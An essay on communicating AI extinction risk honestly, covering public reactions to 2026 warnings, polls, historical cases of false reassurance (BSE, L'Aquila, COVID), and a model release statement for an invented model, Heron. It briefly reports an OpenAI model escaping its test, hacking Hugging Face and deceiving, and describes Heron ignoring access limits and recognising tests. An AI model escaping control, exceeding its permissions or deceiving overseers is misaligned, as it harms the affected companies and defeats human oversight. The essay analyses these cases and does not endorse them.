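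In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that Anthropic's staff believed they were building a weapon of mass destruction that they "likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying". But Hubinger had put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%, which is compatible with thinking that one probably won't happen. Newport also wrote that the staff had declared that they had no interest in stopping, but the posts he quoted contain no such declaration.

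Hubinger could have avoided some of this. He put an exclamation mark after saying that AI could kill all humans, and the sentence about present models came later. If he had begun with "Today's models pose little risk, but we have no plan yet for much more capable ones", anyone quoting his first sentence would have had to include the qualification about today's models.

### A confession, an advertisement or a bid for rules

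Critics interpreted the September statements very differently. Newport took them as a shameless confession. He thought readers should be angry, endorsed a call to boycott the companies' consumer products, and suggested that Congress might act next.

Others saw these warnings as advertising, reasoning that customers and investors pay for power and that AI able to wipe out humanity must be very powerful. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can double as a sales pitch. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the same charge and adds that the warnings distract people from the damage AI already does. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that even stories of AI agents escaping from tests generate press coverage and impress investors.

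A third group suspected that AI developers were issuing the warning to win favourable rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, calls this *regulatory capture*, where companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS interview that Sacks accuses companies like Anthropic of making gloomy claims to promote their models and raise money.

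A listener's view of the motive determines how much they should learn from a warning. Imagine 100 developers, of whom 20 have good reason to be alarmed and 80 don't. Half of the alarmed ones, 10 in all, issue a warning. How many of the others do so depends on what a warning costs or earns them. These numbers are invented:

| How the listener sees a warning | Warnings from the 20 with good reason | Warnings from the 80 without | Share of warnings with good reason |
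|---|---|---|---|
| A costly confession | 10 | 4 | 10 / 14 = 71% |
| Profitable advertising or lobbying | 10 | 32 | 10 / 42 = 24% |
| Could be either, with equal odds | 10 | 18 | 10 / 28 = 36% |

Two people who started with the same 20% estimate could therefore reason correctly and end up at 71% and 24%. But even the more cynical of the two has no reason to go below 20%. If a company would say the same thing whether or not its product was dangerous, its statement is not evidence either way, and people are left with their earlier estimate. Concluding that AI must be safe because the warnings are hype is the same mistake as treating an unproved risk as improbable.

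### Evidence about motives

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the advertising, distraction and regulatory capture stories "clearly false". His best evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also notes that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed.

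This makes it very hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. Their warnings may still work as advertising, because a sincere statement can also be good for business. Knowledge bias also remains possible. People who already expected AI to become enormously powerful were more likely to found or join AI companies, so their long record of saying so could reflect the same one-sided view. Newport suspects something like this. He thinks the companies' leaders are sincere, and attributes their plans to a Silicon Valley belief in salvation through technology.

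Coxon made a better case for his honesty than a company could. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. His resignation is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't show that his claims were correct.

Paul Christiano's warning has a different advantage because it departs from his earlier optimism. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. If the 1978 findings apply to AI, his warning should persuade people more than the same warning from a lifelong pessimist.

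The regulatory capture charge is easier to test than the others, because people can read the rules a company asks for. A licence that costs every developer $50 million would protect large companies from smaller rivals, while a rule that applies only to the largest training runs would mostly burden the large companies. Pachocki's proposal for widely mandated standards isn't specific enough to show which effect it would have.

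None of these tests addresses the charge of hypocrisy. Axios suggests that the obvious response to a company's warning about future AI is to ask why the company is racing to build it. Pachocki answers that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI, and that OpenAI can't influence the field if it falls behind. Listeners may find this unconvincing, but if a developer doesn't answer the question, they are left to supply their own explanation.

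### Reach and the response

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma's post when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million. Politicians from both American parties responded to Coxon's post within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports opposition from the US military.

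Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon simply had a better argument. By September most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so many were already hostile to the industry. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence for or against the claim.

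Polls published afterwards show a worried public, but Americans were worried before. The table pairs results on similar subjects:

| Subject | Before the September warnings | Published after them |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in daily life | 55% expected more harm than good (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% did (Quinnipiac, 30 September) |
| Speed | 71% thought AI was moving too fast (Economist/YouGov, May 2026) | 64% thought it was developing too fast (AP-NORC, 8 October) |
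| What companies should do | 77% wanted them to go slowly and get it right first time (Axios Harris, May 2025) | 77% wanted them to slow down, or to stop until someone can evaluate safety (Quinnipiac, 30 September) |
| Trust | 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly (Bentley–Gallup, July 2026) | 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac, 30 September) |

The earlier figures come from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Semafor. The October figure on speed comes from Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Only the first row compares answers to the same pollster's question, and it shows almost no change. The other pairs differ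 in wording and method, so the drop from 71% to 64% doesn't mean that people became calmer. The public's wish for slower development was just as common in May 2025, which is evidence against attributing it to the September warnings.

The warnings may have changed opinion on extinction itself, which none of these earlier questions covered. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". But someone who put the chance at only 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The result also doesn't show how much of the concern was new, since there is no earlier answer to the same question.

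YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. One week in September can't explain a change over three years, but the subject has begun to divide Americans politically.

Distrust of the companies evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about AI. If 73% are concerned about survival and 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, at least 47% must hold both views. Some may worry because they don't trust the people in charge. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

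Few people appear to want AI to end altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published ten days after Coxon's post, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, which would still allow development to resume. Making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" had 86% support, so those supporters had at least considered one drawback of the policy.

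These answers don't look like dismissal or fatalism. They are also compatible with a Fortune AI reporter's complaint (2026) that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Someone can want the government to set standards without knowing how to bring that about.

### The Engagious focus groups

Polls can't show which speaker or message changed someone's mind. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some evidence on this from shortly before the September statements. Engagious tests political messages by having people turn a dial up or down as they listen. It ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

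The script moved from familiar problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to future catastrophes and then to six proposed policies. In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

In the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked Hugging Face and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

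One explanation is that people can accept an account of a break-in without first deciding whether to trust the head of an AI company. This fits the research on credibility, but the tests can't confirm it. Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. Just removing three executives whom conservatives may dislike could also have helped. The participants were not a random sample of the public, and Engagious does not say how many there were.

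In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so a speaker who wants support for safety testing may not have to persuade anyone that extinction is likely. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general.

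People can also conclude more from an incident than it shows. The break-in at Hugging Face proves that an AI system can ignore its limits and attack a real company, but a listener thinking of *The Terminator*, as some participants were, may take it as a preview of extinction. Newport argues that incidents of this kind involve agents with hacking tools, few safeguards and little supervision over long periods. By his account, OpenAI found no high-severity incidents when it examined tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents. By the rule of three, finding none in 10 million independent cases would put the rate for that kind of work below about 3 in 10 million. That would be weak evidence about agents running unsupervised with hacking tools, so anyone who tells the Hugging Face story should also describe the conditions in which it happened.

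## Honesty, reassurance and persuasion

A speaker can probably alarm more people by telling the Hugging Face story without the conditions in which it happened, or fewer by never mentioning it. The speaker might sincerely believe that either omission is better for the public. Ministers, scientists and health officials have been tempted for decades to leave out facts for the public's good, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone may do so.

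### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the problem in *Discover* magazine in 1989. He felt bound as a scientist to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but as a human being he also wanted to help prevent a disaster. That required public support and therefore news coverage, which called for scary scenarios and simple, dramatic statements, with little mention of doubt. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both." Opponents of climate policy quoted the passage for years as proof that climate scientists exaggerate, often leaving out that last sentence.

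Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication*, quotes a more sympathetic analysis by Chris Russill. Russill argues that scientists who want to inform the public must be honest about their own values and adapt to how the media work. There is some sense in this, since nobody can fit every caveat into a ten-second interview, and a scientist who refuses to try may leave the interview to someone less careful.

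The word "balance" obscures the difference between leaving out detail to save time and hiding a doubt because it would weaken the effect. Listeners can't tell which a speaker has done, so once they know that scientists sometimes hide doubts, they have a reason to discount every warning, including the accurate ones. A statement can be both short and honest. For example, "Serious warming is likely, and we can't rule out something much worse" takes about five seconds to say.

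### Five principles and a sea-level forecast

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The range included the expansion of warmer water and the melting of mountain glaciers, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which the models of the time could not predict. The panel stated this omission beside the figures, but Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer argue in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014) that the values were incomplete and could have led some readers to underestimate the risk.

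They propose five principles for such cases: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a clear statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. Some of these matter in themselves, but others are only means to an end, and scientists may trade those off against one another as long as they do so on principle and don't improvise each time. According to IPBES's *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface*, even the IPCC's working groups on physical science and on impacts had dealt with uncertainty differently.

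The list's main weakness is that it doesn't settle the case it was written for. The IPCC's range was precise, and the panel disclosed what it had left out. Adding a guess about the ice would have made the range more relevant to someone planning a sea wall, but less precise and harder to defend. Giving no range would have been safe but useless. The published figures could mislead people who didn't read the note beside them, so a speaker also needs a rule about what the audience will infer.

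An AI developer who publishes a failure rate for everyday conversations has the same problem. A footnote about what the rate leaves out can make the claim accurate, but most readers may still take the rate as the whole risk.

### Leading people to true beliefs

The philosopher Stephen John thinks speakers should care about what audiences end up believing. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, transparent or honest.

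Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, describes two assumptions that people rely on when they learn from scientists. They assume that a claim deserves belief if it meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to assert only claims that meet those standards. People who reject climate science usually accept the standards but doubt the institutions, often because they judge them by an idealised picture of how scientists behave.

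Openness can backfire. In 2009 someone published many private emails between climate scientists. In one, a researcher wrote of using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline" in a set of data. This looked like fraud to outsiders, but later investigations found none. John worries that admissions of uncertainty can mislead people in the same way, if they take ordinary scientific doubt as a sign of incompetence.

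John illustrates the alternative with a shepherd who sees one wolf. If the villagers would ignore a cry of "wolf" but come running for "a pack of wolves", the false cry gives them the true belief that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading.

But he doesn't allow scientists to say whatever would do good. In *Scientific deceit*, John (2018) condemns *wishful speaking*, in which a scientist makes a claim that falls short of scientific standards because good will follow if people believe it. In his example, an epidemiologist says that a vaccine is safe before she has enough evidence. She is deceiving the public even if vaccination would do more good than harm. Unlike the shepherd, she leads people to a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

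Under this standard, John might let a speaker simplify a good deal to explain that nobody can yet guarantee alignment, because the evidence supports that claim. But the evidence doesn't establish that an advanced system is safe in every situation that matters, or that AI is certain to kill everyone. John would therefore forbid a speaker to assert either, even though he rejects a duty of honesty.

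Figdor's best objection uses John's own rule. John thinks wishful speaking is wrong because it treats people's beliefs as tools. The shepherd also treats the villagers' beliefs as tools, and the truth of one of those beliefs doesn't make the method more respectful.

Moore (2018) raises a more practical problem in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, which is that well-leading only works if the audience doesn't know about it and already trusts the speaker. Moore compares it to the attitude of American doctors in a 1961 survey, 90% of whom preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Most Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies, so the strategy would probably fail for those companies.

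Moore accepts that people can misread what experts disclose, but he points out that they usually rely on legislators, journalists and campaign groups to examine experts for them. During the AIDS epidemic, for instance, ACT-UP activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. Openness about AI could work similarly if independent evaluators can study what a developer discloses and explain it to the public.

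*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, so lying is currently the best way to gain trust. As a remedy, it proposes teaching people that science is fallible. The pattern isn't universal, since Petersen and colleagues found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues the opposite, that institutions often destroy trust when they withhold information to protect it. The two pieces are arguments more than tests, so cases where officials reassured the public and turned out to be wrong are useful evidence.

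### British beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. A government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health. It added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Later that year, the government banned the use of cattle brains, spinal cords and certain other organs in human food.

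Ministers and officials repeated Southwood's reassurance far more often than his warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister John Gummer told the public that beef was safe and offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

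A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips reported in 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers believed the risk was remote. They had been so worried about causing a panic that they campaigned to reassure the public, which the inquiry called a mistake. When people learned the truth, they felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about other risks.

It is impossible to measure how much of that loss came from the reassurance, because people had also died and the protective measures had gaps. In 1995, for example, inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as clean. Candid ministers would still have faced anger about the deaths and the gaps, but they could have pointed to an earlier warning that the risk was real, and people would have had less reason to feel deceived.

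The case also shows that sincere reassurance can mislead. Gummer could believe every word he said and still give people a false picture of the evidence, because "most unlikely" was incomplete without "extremely serious if we are wrong." Anyone who says an AI system is unlikely to escape control should also say that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment is wrong.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

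By early 2009, months of small tremors had frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A local technician was predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists consider unreliable. On 31 March, the day after a tremor of magnitude 4.1, the government's commission on major risks met in the city. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out.

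The public heard something different from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, who said in a television interview that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. When the reporter asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

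The reassuring claim about energy was also wrong. Each one-point increase in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so it would take about 2,000 tremors like the one on 30 March to release as much energy as the earthquake that followed.

Even "unlikely" could mislead people in that situation. Suppose the chance of a large earthquake in an ordinary week is 1 in 100,000, and a series of tremors raises it 100 times, to 1 in 1,000. An earthquake is still unlikely, but someone in a fragile old house now has a much better reason to sleep elsewhere. Some families in L'Aquila traditionally went outdoors after tremors, and relatives of the dead testified that the reassurance had persuaded victims to stay indoors.

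In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis, the official who had told the public not to worry, and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the earthquake risk carelessly and given false reassurance, though many news reports said that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which it suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015, leaving De Bernardinis as the only one convicted.

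The acquittals don't settle whether the seismologists acted responsibly. John argues that they can't clear themselves of irresponsibility just by showing that their statements were literally true. He also thinks scientists can deceive by staying silent, when an audience will take their silence to mean that they have established something they haven't. For example, if an official tells the public that scientists see no danger, and the scientists know this is wrong but don't correct him, many people will assume that he reported their view accurately.

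The reassurance, the collapse of badly built houses, and a trial that set residents against scientists for years may all have contributed to the later distrust in L'Aquila. Nobody can separate their effects now. The families' testimony is evidence that the reassurance changed what people did that night, but it is weaker evidence that the reassurance caused a lasting loss of trust in science.

### Confident claims about vaccines

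In late 2020, the first large trials of COVID-19 vaccines found that two vaccines prevented about 95% of cases with symptoms. The trials had not run long enough to show how long this protection would last, and they provided little evidence about whether vaccinated people could still catch and spread the virus. In July 2021 President Biden nevertheless told a televised meeting, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations." Nine days later, American health authorities described an outbreak in Massachusetts in which about three-quarters of the 469 people infected were fully vaccinated.

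The outbreak didn't show that the vaccines had failed. They still gave good protection against severe illness, and when most people are vaccinated, many of those infected will be vaccinated even if the vaccine works well. But anyone who had believed the president now had a reason to doubt the next official claim.

Real events, such as the beef and earthquake cases, can't show how much distrust came from the overconfident statement rather than from the bad news that followed. To isolate the statement's effect, Batteux and colleagues randomly assigned 328 British adults to read a government announcement that was either certain or openly uncertain, then gave everyone the same disappointing news. Those who had read the certain announcement lost more trust in the government and more of their intention to get vaccinated (*d* = 0.34 for both). If answers follow a bell curve, about 63% of them lost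 more trust than the average person in the other group.

This is the clearest evidence that overconfidence itself does harm, though it comes from one small study. The study also didn't test confident claims that turn out to be right. A confident speaker who happens to be right may fare better than a careful one.

### Speaking bluntly about AI

In these three cases, officials played down a danger to keep people calm. People who worry about AI may also play down its danger, but to seem respectable. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells them to stop in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

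He defines courage as naming the problem you actually believe in, plainly and politely. He approves of a speaker who says "I'm not talking about a tiny risk" and calls the race to superintelligence ridiculously risky. He disapproves of speakers who privately fear extinction but talk about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, or who say even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention when they believe the chance is large.

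Soares recalls a dinner where people worried about AI told an elected official only that future systems might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that AI might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years. Soares also reports that of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky asked to endorse their book, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and the famous people they emailed without an introduction rarely answered. These accounts show that some powerful people will listen to a blunt warning, but not that they would have reacted worse to a milder one.

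The same difficulty affects Soares's account of SB 1047, a California bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. One of its drafters concluded that a weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too timid to make sense, since nobody who feared extinction would ask for annual reports. He thought politicians therefore saw it as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He admits that he and the drafter each read the evidence as support for what they already believed.

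A critic who posts as Buck agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their views. But he thought they shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious, because listeners then feel less free to say they disagree. He also thought that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that politicians had become more receptive mainly because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that blunt speakers had helped make politicians more receptive, and that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

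Other critics object to the certainty in the book's title. The title is conditional, so someone could be 95% sure of it and still put the risk from this route at 38%, if they saw only a 40% chance that anyone would build superintelligence before solving alignment. The critics object to the 95%. They argue that nobody can be so sure of something so theoretical when experts disagree, and that exaggerated certainty makes the whole concern easy to mock. "We don't know whether this is safe, and it is reckless to build it without knowing" is closer to the evidence and alarming enough.

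Soares's supporters can answer that a speaker who is almost certain would be lying if she claimed to be unsure. This is correct, but it only defends her sincerity. In *Scientific deceit*, John describes a climate scientist who sincerely believes, on evidence her colleagues haven't yet reviewed, that warming will be worse than feared. She acts wrongly if she announces this as a scientific finding, even if she turns out to be right. By the same standard, an AI researcher may say that she expects a catastrophe if she makes clear that this is her own judgement and that other experts disagree.

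One reader noticed that all of Soares's good examples contain the word "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it". This wording lets speakers be completely frank about their beliefs without presenting them as established facts. It also works for people who are less worried. Another participant, who put the risk at around 25%, said he couldn't honestly declare that AI development should simply stop, because some ways of stopping it might make matters worse. He would mislead people if he sounded as certain as Soares.

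### Choosing a different topic

Trippenbach and colleagues would avoid the argument by leading with harms to jobs and children, since messages about these did best in the Seismic test. They recommend linking these harms to rules that would also help against catastrophes. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental policy.

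They acknowledge that the plan could get no further than age limits for chatbots, or could provoke the industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. They also found a problem with the most popular theme, jobs. People in their focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against this approach. People notice when a speaker's arguments don't match her real concerns. He has found that frank conversations go better. A law against deepfakes does nothing to stop superintelligence, and there may be too little time to lead people gradually from one subject to the other. An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, reached a similar view after about a year of trying. A Facebook group called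 "Artists Against Generative AI", with 80,000 members, shared the campaign's material but produced no recruits, and campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. This is one organisation's experience, and others might have done it better.

None of this settles whether choosing another topic is dishonest. Every speaker has to choose a topic, and a children's charity doesn't deceive anyone by campaigning for children. John's useful test for silence is whether the audience will wrongly infer that something is established. He also gives an example of an answer that is deceptive even though every word is true. An old man asks how his son is, and the speaker, who knows that the son died that morning, answers, "I saw him yesterday and he seemed fine."

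The table applies this test to four invented speakers.

| What the speaker does | What listeners will probably conclude | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| A children's charity campaigns only about chatbots | The charity works on children's safety | No |
| A campaigner starts with jobs, then says that she worries even more about losing control of AI | Both problems are serious | No |
| A developer lists "the main risks of our model" and leaves out loss of control, which its own staff fear most | The developer isn't very worried about loss of control | Yes |
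| A senator asks a researcher for her greatest fear, and she names bioterrorism when it is extinction | Extinction isn't her main concern | Yes, and her answer is false |

Moore's point about well-leading suggests also checking whether the strategy would still work if the audience knew about it. A campaign that would lose its supporters once they learned its purpose has probably misled them. A campaign could say, "We talk about jobs because more people care about them, and we also want these rules because AI could escape human control," and pass this check. Seismic has published its reasoning, which counts in its favour, although someone who sees only a campaign about jobs won't have read it.

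### The Harvard survey

Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard comes closest to testing Soares's advice. Soares spoke to about 180 people for roughly 13 minutes. The moderator then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

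The question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of power included an instruction to assume that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The table shows results for the 89 people who answered both before and after the event.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Average confidence in the estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
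| Very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
| Strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates how much the audience's answers changed. People chose from seven bands, and the survey counted everyone in the 40–60% band as 50% and everyone in the 60–80% band as 70%. The median therefore jumps 20 points when the middle person moves up one band. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 gave a higher answer and 6 gave a lower one.

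The audience chose to attend, so the result is limited evidence about anyone else. They arrived with a median estimate ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and frank warnings may work well on people who are already worried but badly on others. Some may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, though the survey was anonymous. Half of the attendees are missing from the matched results, including 40 who answered only the first survey, and nobody knows whether they were less convinced.

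The larger gap for the dispute about honesty is that nobody heard a hedged version of the talk. If Soares had said that he expected a catastrophe but that many experts didn't, he might have changed people's views just as much, or less. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear a blunt talk, a hedged talk with the same arguments, or neither.

The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret. It was largest, at 0.8 points on the five-point scale, among people who had known only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. It could equally reflect the confidence heuristic, in which listeners pick up a fluent speaker's certainty. If an hour's talk makes newcomers surer about a question that still divides experts, it has persuaded them but may not have given them a better idea of how much anyone knows.

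## Writing and testing a public statement

Suppose that a developer is about to release an AI model called Heron and has to tell the public what it knows about the model's alignment. The company, the model and these facts are invented:

- Heron answered 1 million messages from past conversations, and 100 of its answers seriously broke the company's rules.
- Testers gave Heron 2,000 staged tasks, and in six of them it ignored a limit on what it could access.
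- Heron often recognises that it is in a test.
- No test has given Heron a real opportunity to escape human control.
- Ashdown, an outside evaluator, has the full results but has not finished its review.

### Two versions to avoid

A developer that wanted to reassure people could write this:

> Heron is our safest model yet. It gave acceptable answers to 99.99% of test messages, and we have found no evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. Independent experts have our results, and our safeguards protect you at all times.

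| Phrase | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "our safest model yet" | It compares Heron only with the company's earlier models, which may not have been safe. |
| "99.99%" | The figure is correct, but at 100 million answers a day it means 10,000 serious failures a day. It also leaves out the staged tasks. |
| "no evidence that it could cause a catastrophe" | The tests could not have produced such evidence. |
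| "Independent experts have our results" | Readers will assume that the experts approved of them. |
| "at all times" | Nobody can promise this. |

Only the last phrase goes beyond what anyone could know. The others could all be true and still leave readers thinking someone has shown that Heron is safe.

A developer can also go wrong in the other direction:

> Nobody can or ever will control advanced AI. Our tests are worthless because Heron detects when we are watching. It could wipe out humanity at any moment, and if we don't release it, someone else will release something worse.

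| Phrase | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "nobody ever will" | It turns "not now" into "never". |
| "worthless" | The tests do measure everyday misconduct, and Heron recognises tests often, not always. |
| "at any moment" | Nothing in the results shows that Heron has this ability. The fear is mainly about more capable models. |
| "someone else will" | It treats the outcome as fixed, and excuses the company for a decision that the company is making. |

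### A better statement

This version has about 160 words:

> We cannot guarantee that Heron will behave as people intend in every situation that matters. Nobody can yet guarantee this for advanced AI. We had Heron answer a million messages from past conversations, and it seriously broke our rules in 10 of every 100,000 answers (95% margin of error: 8 to 12). The rate in real use could be higher. In 2,000 staged tasks, Heron ignored a limit on its access six times. Heron often recognises tests, so we cannot tell from these results what it would do if it could escape our control. We cannot put a number on that risk, and the harm could be extreme. We do not give Heron access to the systems that monitor it, and we will withdraw it if it tries to disable them. Ashdown, an independent evaluator, has our full results, and on 1 March it will publish a review that we cannot veto. Customers can limit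 what Heron can access, and legislators can require outside checks.

The margin of error is about two standard deviations each way. If failures are rare and independent, a count of 100 has a standard deviation of about √100, or 10, so the range is 80 to 120 failures per million answers, or 8 to 12 per 100,000. The margin accounts only for chance in which messages the testers drew. It doesn't cover differences between replayed messages and real use, which once made the true rate of a type of cheating about 20 times OpenAI's forecast. The statement therefore needs the sentence about real use as well as the margin.

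Evidence supports some parts of the statement better than others, and none of it comes from experiments on statements about alignment.

| Part | Evidence or judgement? |
|---|---|
| What the company tested and found, with a range | Evidence from other fields. Ranges around official figures cost little or no trust. |
| What the tests cannot show | Evidence from COVID-19. Warnings about weak evidence make people rely on a figure less, as they should. |
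| Why the tests cannot show it | Judgement. Explaining the weakness did not soften people's reactions, but it lets outsiders check the reasoning. |
| "We cannot put a number on that risk" | Judgement, for the sake of honesty. In a climate study, a similar admission lowered trust when it followed a full range. |
| What the company is doing, and who is checking | Partial evidence from food safety. |
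| What would make the company withdraw Heron | Judgement. |
| What customers and legislators can do | Partial evidence, mostly from health warnings, that messages work better when people believe a response would help. |

The food safety evidence comes from research by Frewer and others. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) report in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that people in that research accepted uncertainty from the scientific process more readily than uncertainty caused by government inaction. Hart and colleagues infer that uncertainty will alarm people less if they also hear what the authorities are doing about it.

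The climate study presents the hardest choice, because the Heron statement also gives a range and then describes a larger risk that has none. The statement includes both because omitting the range would withhold useful information and omitting the larger risk would mislead people. It opens with the lack of a guarantee so that readers don't first mistake the range for the whole risk. Nobody appears to have tested whether this order helps.

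The withdrawal condition names one act so that outsiders can tell whether the company has kept its promise. A vaguer promise, such as "We will act if we see serious problems", would let the company decide afterwards what counts as serious. Even the specific promise is useless if Heron disables its monitoring without anyone noticing, which is one reason to have an outside evaluator.

### Versions for legislators, journalists and investors

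Legislators need to know which decisions are theirs. They also need to know that the company has a stake in those decisions:

> No company can yet guarantee that an advanced AI will behave as people intend, and we cannot put a number on the risk that Heron would act against us if it could. Ashdown is checking our results because we invited it. You could require such checks before release, require companies to report incidents, or leave both voluntary. The first two would cost us money, so please ask Ashdown for its advice as well as ours.

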